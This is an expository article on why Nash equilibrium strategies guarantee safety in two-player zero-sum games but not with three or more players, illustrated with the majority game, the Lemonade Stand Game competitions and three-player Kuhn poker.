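# Strong agents for games with more than two players, and what Nash equilibrium does and does not guarantee them

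## Why an equilibrium strategy is safe with two players and not with three

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. According to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the programs that first surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium.

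An equilibrium strategy is attractive in a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, because a player who follows it cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears with a third player, and most situations that interest people outside games have more than two sides. Explaining why it disappears requires a few definitions and a short proof.

### The basic concepts

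Ann and Bob play Rock-Paper-Scissors for a dollar a round. Whatever Ann wins, Bob loses, so their results always add up to zero, which makes it a **zero-sum game**. Chess is effectively zero-sum too. A win scores one point and a draw scores each player half a point, so the total is always one. Subtracting half a point from each player's score would make the total zero without changing either player's incentives.

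Ann and Bob could instead move in turn. Ann writes her choice on a slip of paper and keeps it face down, and then Bob announces his. The game is essentially the same, but this version makes it clear that Rock-Paper-Scissors is a game of **imperfect information**, because Bob must act without seeing a fact that matters to him. Poker is also a game of imperfect information because of its hidden cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes another example, a chess variant in which neither player can see the opponent's pieces on certain squares.

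A **strategy** is a full plan, covering every situation in which a player might have to act. In chess, a strategy for White would cover every position with White to move. Nobody could write all of that down, but the concept lets mathematicians treat a long game as one in which each player makes a single choice, at the same time as the others. A list with one strategy for each player is a **strategy profile**.

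A **mixed strategy** is a plan that includes chance. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, illustrates it with a penalty kick. The kicker aims right, middle or left, and the goalkeeper picks a direction at the same moment. A table gives the number of goals in ten kicks for each pair of choices. Forgó made up the numbers, though they are not absurd.

| Kicker aims | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
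|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots to the same side can be sure of only 5 goals in ten, because a keeper who works this out will go there. If he instead shoots right five times in twelve, left five times in twelve and down the middle the remaining two, in an unpredictable order, he scores about 7.17 in ten on average whichever way the keeper goes. No other plan guarantees more. This is his **maximin value**, the highest average score a player can guarantee when all the others try to minimize it.

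A **best response** is a strategy that earns the most given the other players' strategies. If Bob always plays Rock, Ann's best response is Paper. If Bob plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability, all of Ann's strategies earn zero on average, so all of them are best responses.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Rock against Paper is not an equilibrium, because the player who chose Rock would do better with Scissors.

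Programs usually reach only an **approximate equilibrium**, or epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Ann and Bob play Rock Paper Scissors for a dollar a round. Ann plays Rock 34% of the time and Paper and Scissors 33% each, while Bob chooses among the three at random with equal probability. Bob could gain an average of one cent a round by always playing Paper, and Ann could gain nothing by changing her strategy, so this is an approximate equilibrium with an epsilon of one cent.

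### Two existence theorems

In a paper on parlour games, *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, von Neumann (1928) asked how someone in a game with any number of players should play to get the best result he can. As Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann defined games for any number of players, with gains that add up to zero, but found that he could prove the existence of best strategies only for two players.

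For two players he compared two positions. Suppose Ann must reveal her strategy before Bob chooses. The best she can secure is the maximum, over her strategies, of the minimum that Bob can hold her to. Suppose Bob must reveal his first. Then she gets the minimum, over his strategies, of the maximum she can reach. Going second never hurts, so the first number is never larger than the second. In the penalty game without chance they are 5 and 8, and the gap between them is why neither player can settle on a fixed choice. Von Neumann's **minimax theorem** states that once players may mix, the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The penalty game then has the single number 7.17 from both sides. That number is the **value** of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe it as an amount a player can guarantee even if the opponent knows her strategy. (He may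 know her probabilities, that is. He may not know what she will draw this time.)

More than twenty years later, Nash allowed any number of players and dropped the zero-sum condition. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved in one page that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix strategies, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a more elementary proof. The later proof uses a rule that adjusts any profile. For each player, the rule finds the unmixed strategies that would earn more than the player is earning now, raises their probabilities in proportion to the improvement, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rule is continuous, so a theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer implies that it leaves at least one profile unchanged.

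That profile must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one unmixed strategy that does no better than his average, so the rule gives it no increase. If any of his other strategies got an increase, the scaling would shrink this strategy's share and the profile would change. Since the rule leaves the profile unchanged, no strategy gets an increase, and no player can gain by switching.

Nash's theorem covers more games than von Neumann's, but it gives up von Neumann's guarantee of what a player can be sure of getting. It establishes only that there is a profile of strategies that no player has a reason to leave on his own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's strategy in such a profile also provides von Neumann's guarantee.

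### The proof for two players

When Ann plays s and Bob plays t, Ann wins A(s, t) on average and Bob wins −A(s, t). If s and t form an equilibrium, we call Ann's average winnings v.

Bob cannot gain by switching from t, so −A(s, t′) is at most −v for any other strategy t′. This means A(s, t′) is at least v. Ann therefore earns at least v with s whatever Bob plays, even if he plays recklessly, stupidly or maliciously.

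Ann also cannot guarantee herself more than v. Bob could play t, and since she cannot gain by switching from s, none of her strategies gets more than v against t. Her maximin value is therefore v. She has only one maximin value, so every equilibrium of the game gives her the same payoff.

Suppose there is a second equilibrium, s\* and t\*, and Ann plays s from the first while Bob plays t\* from the second. Ann's s guarantees her at least v, and Bob's t\* limits her to at most v, so she gets exactly v. Neither can do better by switching strategies, because the other's strategy already sets that limit, so s and t\* also form an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability. It means that two players can each compute an equilibrium separately, by different methods, and the strategies they play will still form an equilibrium.

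The guarantee also weakens gradually, which matters for programs that only approximate an equilibrium. If s and t form an approximate equilibrium, Bob can push Ann at most epsilon below her payoff there. That payoff is at most epsilon below v, because otherwise she could gain more than epsilon by switching to an exact equilibrium strategy. So by playing s she is sure of at least v minus twice epsilon.

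In some games the value is not zero, because one seat is better than the other. In two-player poker, for instance, one player always acts before the other. But if the players take turns in the two seats, the advantage cancels out, and the equilibrium player breaks even or better on average over both. She can still lose any particular match through bad luck.

### How a safe strategy wins

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an equilibrium strategy only ensures that a player doesn't lose on average. If Ann picks evenly at random among the three moves and Bob always plays Rock, Ann breaks even, though she could have won a dollar a round with Paper. Why, then, do programs that play equilibrium strategies beat strong human players at poker?

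If we add a fourth move, Feather, which loses to Rock and Scissors and ties with Paper and itself, mixing evenly over the old three moves is still an equilibrium strategy. Against it, Feather loses two rounds in three on average, so an opponent who plays Feather one time in ten loses nearly seven cents a round to Ann, even if she doesn't notice. Larger games have many moves like Feather, which earn less than the best available against equilibrium play, and people make them constantly because nobody can work out all the right ones.

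Sources differ on how reliably an equilibrium strategy benefits from an opponent's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm write that in more complex games an equilibrium player will win on average if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions. Schmid writes that the equilibrium player may win, but may also fail to exploit any of the weaknesses in an opponent's strategy. Schmid's account is more accurate, since always playing Rock is a terrible strategy that still breaks even against an even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors. An equilibrium player gains only from mistakes that lose to its own strategy.

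Ann could watch Bob and switch to Paper, but she would then no longer be playing the safe strategy, and Bob might switch to Scissors. Brown and Sandholm write that, except in small games, the known ways of learning an opponent's habits need too many rounds to compete with people.

A player's worst-case result is also a poor measure of its strength in the ordinary sense. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both have the same worst result, a loss, but the first is clearly the better player.

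### What a third player breaks

The proof depends on the step where the signs change. Bob cannot gain by leaving his equilibrium strategy, so Ann cannot lose by it, because money can only pass between the two of them.

With a third player, Cat, the three results still add up to zero, but Bob's loss no longer has to be Ann's gain. In about the smallest game that shows this, Ann either stays out or enters. If she enters, Bob chooses left or right. Cat makes no choices but can gain or lose.

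| What happens | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann enters, Bob goes left | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Ann enters, Bob goes right | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Ann entering and Bob going left is an equilibrium, because Ann would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out and Bob would drop from 1 to 0 by going right. If Bob goes right by mistake, his payoff falls by 1 and Ann's falls by 3, while Cat, who had no part in the mistake, gains 4. Ann loses the most, even though she followed her equilibrium strategy and the mistake was Bob's.

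Bob may not have blundered, either. He and Cat together get −1 when he goes left and 2 when he goes right, so going right can benefit both if Cat pays him a little on the side. An equilibrium rules out gains for one player changing strategy alone, but not for two players changing together. Nash stated explicitly that the theory assumes each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. This limitation doesn't matter in a two-player game, because a single opponent has nobody to collude with.

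Ann still has a safe strategy, which is to stay out and get 0 for certain. A maximin strategy like this exists in games of any size, and Schmid points out that one can find it by imagining that a single enemy controls all the other players. With two players, the safe strategy and the equilibrium strategy coincide, but here Ann has to choose between a certain 0 and a strategy that gets her 1 if Bob plays his equilibrium strategy. Treating all the other players as one enemy is also pessimistic, and in many games it guarantees a player very little.

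An approximate equilibrium has the same limitation. With two players, a small epsilon keeps the possible loss small. With three, it still limits what each player could gain by deviating, but it doesn't limit what a player could lose when someone else deviates.

### Equilibria that do not fit together

So far, Ann has suffered only when someone left the equilibrium. Interchangeability, the second half of the two-player proof, also fails with three players, which can hurt Ann even if nobody makes a mistake.

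The standard illustration is the Battle of the Sexes. It has two players, but their interests partly agree, so it is not zero-sum. A wife and a husband choose separately between the opera and a football match. Both want to be together, she would rather it were the opera, and he would rather it were the football. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, use these payoffs, with hers first:

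| | Husband: opera | Husband: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite event with probability 3/5. In the third, they miss each other more than half the time and each earns 1.2 on average, which is less than either would earn in the other two.

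If the wife plays her part of the opera equilibrium and the husband plays his part of the football equilibrium, they sit in different places and get 0 each, the worst result in the table. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but the two strategies together are not an equilibrium. This is the **equilibrium selection problem**. Nash noted in his original one-page paper that in the two-person zero-sum case all equilibria give the players the same expectations, "but this need not occur in general."

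The mixed equilibrium shows that an equilibrium strategy is not always safe. In it, the wife chooses the opera with probability 3/5 and earns 1.2 on average, as long as the husband also plays his equilibrium strategy. If he always goes to the football instead, her average falls to 0.8. She could guarantee an average of 1.2, whatever he does, by choosing the opera with probability 2/5, which means favouring the event she likes less.

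Players who choose different equilibria can end up much worse off than spending an evening alone. Schmid uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers reach a crossroads and each stops or goes. In one equilibrium the first driver stops and the second goes, and in another they do the reverse. If each driver picks the equilibrium in which he goes, they crash, and the harm can be made arbitrarily large.

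People settle on an equilibrium partly by means that are not in the payoffs. Nash's 1951 paper lists a game much like the Battle of the Sexes as "unsolvable", with the remark that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of its equilibria. Nash gives no details of the tests, but a player who knew about that tendency would have had useful information that calculating equilibria could not provide.

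### The dummy player

The same problems can arise when three players are in pure competition, so they don't depend on the partly shared interests in the Battle of the Sexes. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The original players' choices and payoffs stay the same. In the Battle of the Sexes, the third player loses 5 whenever the couple meet and gets 0 when they miss each other.

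The three payoffs now always add up to zero, so this is a three-player zero-sum game. The dummy cannot influence anything, so the couple face the same choices as before, with the same three equilibria and the same risk that each plays their part of a different one. Any problem that can arise in a two-player game that isn't zero-sum can therefore arise in a three-player zero-sum game. Computing an equilibrium is also at least as hard, since a fast method for three-player zero-sum games would give a fast method for all two-player games, and nobody has found one.

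The construction proves that the zero-sum condition alone does not make an equilibrium strategy safe with three players. But the dummy is artificial, since people don't normally play games with someone who cannot move. Whether a game they do play is as awkward as the Battle of the Sexes has to be checked for each game.

With more than two players, three questions that can be treated as one in a two-player zero-sum game need separate answers. The first is whether anyone can find an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists but gives no practical way to find it in a large game. The second is which equilibrium a player should follow if there are several, and the third is whether following it wins.

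With three or more players, a unique equilibrium removes the problem of choosing among equilibria, but it does not guarantee a player's result. Nash's own three-player example, a simplified poker with one card each, has exactly one equilibrium. If all three players follow it, their average results are −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243, in the order in which they act. The two-player proof does not guarantee a player that average if the others play differently. Conversely, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with methods that are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

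## Majority voting and the Lemonade Stand Game: equilibrium players who lose

The majority game causes the same problem as a game with a dummy player, but all three of its players have a real choice.

### The majority game

Ann, Bob and Cat each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. If all three pick the same number, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the two who agree win 1/2 each and the third loses 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, and the game is **symmetric**, meaning that the rules treat all three players alike.

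Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1, because anyone who switched would be alone and their payoff would drop from 0 to −1.

In the third equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. If Bob and Cat disagree, Ann is in the majority whichever number she picks and wins 1/2. If they agree, she gets 0 by matching them and −1 by not matching them. Bob and Cat disagree half the time, which adds 1/4 to Ann's average payoff. A quarter of the time they agree on the number she didn't pick, which subtracts 1/4. She averages 0 with either number, so she can't do better than tossing a coin herself.

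The game has no other equilibria. If one player is certain to pick 1, the others do best to pick 1 too, and the same goes for 0. If all three players randomize, each must be indifferent between the two numbers, which happens only when the other two players' probabilities of picking 1 add up to one. That holds for every pair only if all three probabilities are 1/2.

All three equilibria are worth 0 to every player, so it might seem not to matter which one Ann follows. Her average payoffs show that it does:

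| | Bob and Cat always pick 0 | Bob and Cat always pick 1 | Bob and Cat toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann always picks 0** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Ann always picks 1** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann tosses a coin** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

Each row is an equilibrium strategy for Ann, and each column is what Bob and Cat would do in some equilibrium, yet Ann loses in four of the nine cells. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the game to make this point and to show that programs which learn only by playing copies of themselves can end up on the losing side of the vote.

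### What a player can hold against a coalition

Ann's maximin value is −1/2. If she picks 1 with probability p, she loses p on average when both opponents pick 0, and 1 − p when both pick 1. One of these losses is always at least 1/2, and tossing a fair coin makes both exactly 1/2, so that is her safest strategy. She still loses half a point a round on average to any two opponents who vote together.

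Ge and colleagues credit the example to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used a three-player majority vote in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* to show how much three-player games differ from two-player games. In their version, the players only try to find a partner, each by naming one of the other two. If two players name each other, they win 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Otherwise, all three get 0.

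The maximin value is the expected payoff Ann can guarantee herself even if Bob and Cat coordinate against her. If Bob and Cat always pick 1, Ann can notice and join them, which brings her back to 0. To keep her at −1/2 whatever she does, they have to switch sides together, unpredictably, using a signal that she cannot see. If they randomize independently, one of her two choices earns at least 0 on average, whatever probabilities they use. For example, if Bob and Cat each pick 1 with probability 0.8, Ann can always pick 1 and earn an average of 0.12 a round.

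In a symmetric game the maximin value can never be better than an **equal share**, the total payoff divided by the number of players. If some strategy guaranteed more than that, all the players could use it at once and together win more than there is. So a player who aims only for the maximin value is planning for the result of being left out. Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, set out to do better. They argue that in any game with a fixed total and at least three players, a coordinated team can exploit the rest, so a player should try to be in the team. ("Any" is too strong, since there are games in which nobody's choice affects the payoffs, but it is true of the majority game.)

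### The Lemonade Stand Game

Martin Zinkevich of Yahoo! Research invented a game in which finding a partner is harder, because there are many ways to cooperate and the players can't communicate. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes three people selling lemonade on a beach that circles an island, with twelve spots arranged like the numbers on a clock. Every night they simultaneously choose their spots for the next day, at no cost. Prices are fixed, and customers go to the nearest stand. The game lasts 100 days, and a player's score is the sum of the daily payoffs.

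If the stands are all on different spots, a player's payoff is the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. With Ann at 3 o'clock, Cat at 6 and Bob at 10, the gaps are 3, 4 and 5, so Ann gets 3 + 5 = 8, Cat gets 3 + 4 = 7 and Bob gets 4 + 5 = 9. If two stands share a spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three share a spot, each gets 8. The total is always 24, so an equal share is 8.

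Put more simply, the other two stands cut the ring into two arcs, and a player alone on her spot gets the length of the arc she is in. Her position within that arc affects the other players' payoffs but not her own.

If the stands are evenly spaced, at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, everyone gets 8. Now suppose Ann is at 12, Bob is opposite her at 6, and Cat is at 3. Both arcs between Ann and Bob have length 6, so Cat gets 6 on any of the twelve spots, including the two already taken, and Ann and Bob share the other 18. With Cat at 3, they get 9 each. If she moves towards Ann, Ann's payoff falls and Bob's rises by the same amount.

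Cat's maximin value is also 6. If she picks a spot uniformly at random, she averages 6 against two opposite stands and more against any other arrangement (7.5, for example, if the other two are three spots apart). She cannot guarantee more, because Ann and Bob can stand opposite each other.

### Which placements are equilibria

The arcs also make it easy to find the equilibria in which nobody randomizes. If the other two players are on different spots, the best Cat can do is stand in the longer arc, which is worth at least 6. The shorter arc is worth at most 6, and sharing a spot is worth exactly 6. So three players on different spots are in equilibrium exactly when each gets at least 6, which means that no gap between neighbouring stands is longer than 6.

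Two players on the same spot get 6 each, and either could gain by moving unless the third is directly opposite them. Three players on the same spot are never in equilibrium, because any one of them could raise their payoff from 8 to 12 by moving.

If Ann's spot is fixed, there are 53 of these equilibria, the same number that Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues give in *EA2*. There are 25 ways to choose three gaps of between 1 and 6 that add up to 12, and two ways to seat Bob and Cat in each, which makes 50. The other three have two players together and the third opposite. Only two of the 53 are evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm, who use the game to illustrate equilibrium selection, give even spacing as the equilibrium, but for a simpler payoff rule than the tournament's, in which each player wants to be as far from the others as possible.

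In 33 of the 53 equilibria, two of the stands are directly opposite each other, so at least one player gets only 6. This is a worse predicament than in the majority game, where Ann can join the two opponents who always pick 1. Cat, facing two stands opposite each other, is already playing a best response, and she still gets 2 a day less than an equal share.

Cat can do even worse if the players follow different equilibria. Suppose Ann plays 1 from the equilibrium at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock, Cat plays 2 from the one at 2, 6 and 10, and Bob plays 3 from the one at 3, 7 and 11. Ann and Bob get 11 each, and Cat gets 2, the lowest payoff in the game. Zinkevich and colleagues designed the competition so that entrants would have to work on selecting an equilibrium and "convincing" others to play it.

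### The first tournament

Before the first competition, Zinkevich ran a trial in which a program that stayed on one spot for the whole game beat a variety of sophisticated AI programs. He told the competitors about it. Nine teams entered in December 2009, and every combination of three programs played. Sykulski and colleagues, who won with a program called EA², report these average payoffs per day:

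| Program | How it chose its spot | Average |
|---|---|---|
| EA² (Southampton and Imperial) | Stayed put or moved opposite an opponent, depending on how they played | 8.62 |
| Pujara (Yahoo! Research) | Stayed put until its payoff fell too low | 8.52 |
| RL3 (Rutgers) | Stayed put or moved opposite an opponent, with some extra tricks | 8.51 |
| Waugh (Carnegie Mellon) | Modified fictitious play | 8.20 |
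| ACT-R (Carnegie Mellon) | Alternated between staying and following, depending on results | 8.15 |
| Schapire (Princeton) | Modified fictitious play | 7.75 |
| Brown | Bayesian and regret methods | 7.67 |
| FrozenPontiac (Michigan) | Modified fictitious play | 7.58 |
| Kuhlmann (UT Austin) | Picked uniformly at random | 6.99 |

Fictitious play means choosing the best response to how often the opponents have used each spot so far. Regret methods favour the choices that would have earned more in earlier rounds.

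The last line matters most for the theory. If everyone picks uniformly at random, every spot is equally good, so random play is an equilibrium strategy. It is also the maximin strategy, which guarantees 6, and it scored 6.99. But nobody can cooperate with a program that moves at random, and the others cooperated with each other at its expense.

Staying on one spot did well because it makes a player a good partner, though repeating one move would be a bad plan in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose Bob never moves and Cat moves at random. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, calculate that Ann averages 6 + a − a²/12 if she stands a spots from Bob. Her average is about 6.9 at one spot away, 8.25 at three, and a maximum of 9 directly opposite him. So if Ann acts in her own interest, she moves opposite Bob, which is also best for him, and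 he averages 9 too.

### How EA² found a partner

EA² measures how closely each opponent matches two ideal types: a "stick" player, who never moves, and a "follow" player, who always moves to the spot opposite where another player stood the day before. For each type, the program averages the distance between the opponent's move and the ideal type's, giving each day three quarters of the weight of the day after it. It takes the square root of the distances before averaging, which makes small departures from the type count for more relative to large ones.

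EA² then either stays put or follows, whichever earns more against the types of opponent it infers it is facing. Against one stick player and one random player, following earns 9 on average and staying put earns 8. Against a follower and a random player, staying put earns 9 and following earns 8. Against two followers, staying put earns 12, because both of them move to the same spot on the far side of the island. EA² stays on one spot for the first five days to avoid looking random itself.

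When the other two players have already paired up, EA² follows a separate plan. It picks whichever of them is more of a follower and uses what the team called carrot and stick. First it sits on that opponent's spot, which cuts the opponent's payoff to 6. Later it moves to a spot where pairing with EA² would give the opponent a higher payoff than the old pairing.

Sykulski and colleagues tested EA² against pairs drawn from five of the other programs, and it scored more than an equal share against every pair except Pujara and RL3. Against those two, it averaged 6.84, while RL3 got 7.91 and Pujara 9.23. RL3 was quicker to move opposite Pujara, and EA² spent much of the game trying to separate them.

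This kind of cooperation decided the tournament rankings. When three players choose at random, two stands are opposite each other on 22.9% of days. Zinkevich and colleagues found that this happened on 67.6% of days in 2009 and 96.7% in the second competition, in November 2010. In both years, counting only the payoffs from those days left the ranking unchanged.

Two players can score even more by cooperating in a different way, called a "sandwich". They stand on either side of the third player and get 11 each, leaving the third with 2. A sandwich is not an equilibrium, because the player in the middle can escape by moving. Somebody got less than 6 on 14.8% of days in 2009 and only 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% for random play. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that giving up a stable partner for a short-term gain may not have been worthwhile.

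People can learn to cooperate in this way too. In *Coordination in Multi-Player Human-Computer Groups*, Mazliah and Gal had pairs of students play 30 rounds against EA². EA² did significantly better than students who had practised only with other people, but not significantly better than those who had practised with programs. Among students who had practised with two programs, the better scorer in each pair stood opposite another player in about 25 of the 30 rounds, and the worse scorer in about 15.

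### What replaced computing an equilibrium

According to *The Future of Multiagent Learning*, an essay on the Lemonade Stand Game competition's website, the top three entrants in 2009 knew about regret minimization and other standard AI methods but chose not to use them. The essay describes their approach as playing an equilibrium and waiting for others to join in. The equilibria were easy to find, so the entrants had little to compute, but they had to work out whether to lead or to follow.

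General learning methods such as regret matching tended to lose to very simple rules, in large part because they were too slow to find a partner. Wunder and colleagues note that many games are settled within the first several rounds, with two players cooperating and the third left out. A program that spends those rounds gathering data looks erratic to the other two, who then partner with each other.

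Munoz de Cote and colleagues, who included the makers of EA², then built a program that plans further ahead. TeamUP classifies each player as a leader, a follower of a particular player, or neither, and learns how its own leading and following change what the others do. To avoid a long period of random exploration, it starts by assigning high values to situations in which an opponent follows it and low values to those in which it is left out. The researchers re-ran the 2009 tournament with TeamUP added and without Brown's program, which was too slow. TeamUP won with 8.58 to EA²'s 8.46. The researchers already knew the 2009 results, so this was an easier test than the original.

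How well any program does depends heavily on who else is playing, and Wunder and colleagues have the clearest evidence of this. They sorted strategies by depth of reasoning. Level 0 either stays put or moves at random. Level 1 is the best reply to level 0, and moves opposite whichever opponent is steadier. Level 2 is the best reply to players like that, and mostly waits for them to come to it. They then added two programs of their own to the entries from each year:

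| Added program | Against the 2009 entries | Against the 2010 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, quick to move opposite a steady opponent | 1st of 10 (8.72) | 10th of 11 (7.80) |
| Level 2, almost always waits | 5th of 10 (8.10) | 1st of 11 (8.30) |

The 2009 field had several programs that were easy to follow. By 2010 most entrants were trying to get opposite another player, and those who could outwait them had the advantage. TeamUP scored 8.25, the best of the programs that teams submitted that year and just behind the patient newcomer.

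For the 2011 competition, Zinkevich changed the rules so that each spot had one, two or three customers, redrawn at random for each game. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012), in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, describe the winner, their own program from Rutgers. An equal share was now worth 48 on average, and Rutgers scored 50.4, ahead of Harvard with 49.0.

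Their method first finds the best spot against two random opponents. It then finds the best spot against one random opponent and one who has made that first calculation, and then takes the reasoning one step further. These steps usually identify the few spots where the players are likely to end up. The remaining problem is much like the game of Chicken. Two players may both want the best spot, and each has to decide how long to put up with a collision in the hope that the other will leave. The method compares what a player has lost so far by staying with what she would gain if the other gave way, using an estimate of how patient the opponents are.

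Wunder and colleagues also found that more reasoning was not always better. Most of the 2011 entries opened at level 1 or below, so opening at level 2 did best and level 3 did worse. An entry under the name Chapman, from the team that won in 2009, came seventh out of eight. In *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, Chapman looks back on his early success and later failure and concludes that how accurately a model predicts the opponents matters more than how realistic or precise it is.

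## Three-player Kuhn poker: a solved game with endlessly many equilibria

In the Lemonade Stand Game, players see where the others stood the day before, so they can find a partner by watching. Poker players see one another's bets but not one another's cards. Three-player Kuhn poker is one of the smallest games with this kind of hidden information, and it has published exact equilibria, so researchers can test directly whether an equilibrium strategy wins.

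The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the two-player original in 1950. The three-player version later served as a test game at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Researchers still try out new equilibrium-finding programs on it, as in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

### The rules and one hand

The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann, Bob and Cat each put one chip, the **ante**, into the pot and get one card. Nobody sees the fourth card. Ann acts first, then Bob, then Cat. Until someone bets, each player can **check**, which costs nothing, or bet one chip. After a bet, each of the others in turn either **calls**, by paying one chip too, or **folds** and gives up any claim to the pot. Nobody can raise. If at least two players remain, they show their cards and the player with the highest card wins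 the pot.

Suppose Ann has the 2, Bob the 3 and Cat the 4. Ann and Bob check, and Cat bets. Ann folds and Bob calls. Cat wins a pot of five chips, two of which were her own, so she gains 3, Bob loses 2 and Ann loses 1. Bob's call wasn't foolish, because Cat could have been **bluffing**, which means betting with a weak card in the hope that the others fold. Bob would then have gained 3.

There are 24 equally likely deals. Each player can face four betting situations with each of four cards, so a strategy consists of 16 probabilities, and a profile of three strategies consists of 48.

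### A family of equilibria

In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) began with the obvious decisions. A player with the 4 should always call a bet, and a player with the 1 should always fold to one. A player with the 2 should fold after a bet and a call, since at least one of the other two must have a higher card. Rules like these settle 21 of the 48 probabilities.

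For the other 27, they ran counterfactual regret minimization from many random starting points and looked for patterns in the results. This self-play algorithm keeps a regret score for every action. They then proved that the patterns are equilibria. A player's average payoff changes linearly with each of their probabilities, so they checked, one probability at a time, that no change raises the payoff.

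In all of these equilibria, Ann always checks at her first turn. If Bob checks too, Cat bets whenever she has the 4 and also bluffs with half of her 2s, half of her 1s, or a mixture. Bob may also bluff with the 1 or the 2. The larger of his two bluffing probabilities, b, can take any value from 0 to 1/4, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

With k = 1/24, the chance of any particular deal, the average payoffs per hand are:

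| | Ann (acts first) | Bob (second) | Cat (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formula** | −k(1/2 + b) | −k/2 | k(1 + b) |
| **Chips per 1,000 hands, b = 0** | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
| **Chips per 1,000 hands, b = 1/4** | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |

Cat does best because she acts last, after seeing what the others did. Bob's payoff doesn't depend on b, but Ann's and Cat's do. By choosing b, he can move up to about ten chips per thousand hands from Ann to Cat, and the strategies still form an equilibrium. The two-player game also has a family of equilibria with one free number, but each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

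### How Bob moves money from Ann to Cat

Bob's bluffs don't take the money from Ann directly. In the version where Cat bluffs only with the 2, suppose Bob goes from never betting to b = 1/4, bluffing with a quarter of his 1s and a quarter of his 2s.

If Bob only bluffed, Ann could profit by calling every time she had the 3. To prevent this, he also has to bet with the 4, often enough that calling with the 3 gains Ann nothing on average. Compared with folding, calling gains her four chips if Bob is bluffing and loses her one if he has the 4. When Ann has the 3 and Cat has folded, Bob has the 4 in two of the possible deals, the 1 in one and the 2 in one. The gains and losses balance when his probability of betting the 4 is twice the sum of his probabilities of bluffing with the 1 and with the 2. If he bluffs with each of those cards 1/4 of the time, he must bet the 4 every time.

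Adding up the 24 deals gives the effect of each change, in chips:

| Bob's change | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets a quarter of his 1s | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Bets a quarter of his 2s | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Bets all his 4s | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **−1/4** | **0** | **+1/4** |

The bluffs help Ann and hurt Cat. The bets with the 4 do the opposite, and their effect is larger. When Ann has the 3 against Bob's 4, she calls half the time and loses an extra chip. This happens in two deals, so it costs her one chip in all. When Cat has the 2 against Bob's 4, she would have bluffed half the time if he had checked, and he would have called and won an extra chip. Since he bets first, she folds and saves that chip, again in two deals. Bob therefore gains a chip from Ann and gives one up from Cat. (He also has to call Cat's bets more often with the 3, because his check now shows that he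 doesn't have the 4. That doesn't change anyone's average.)

Changing seats after each hand doesn't remove this problem. Suppose Bob and Cat are friends. When Ann sits first, Bob second and Cat third, Bob plays b = 1/4. When Bob sits first, Cat second and Ann third, Cat plays b = 0 so that Bob loses less. When Ann sits second, she can choose which friend gets more, but her own payoff is fixed. She averages −3k/4 per hand in the first seat, −k/2 in the second and +k in the third, for an overall loss of about 3.5 chips per thousand hands. The players' strategies form an equilibrium in every hand, so Ann can't do better by changing only hers.

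Szafron and colleagues mention that Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman had earlier constructed a poker endgame specifically so that one player could shift money between the other two. The same thing can happen in three-player Kuhn poker, though nobody designed the game for it.

### Strategies from different equilibria

In the same paper, Szafron and colleagues give an example in which Bob pays for choosing a different equilibrium from Cat.

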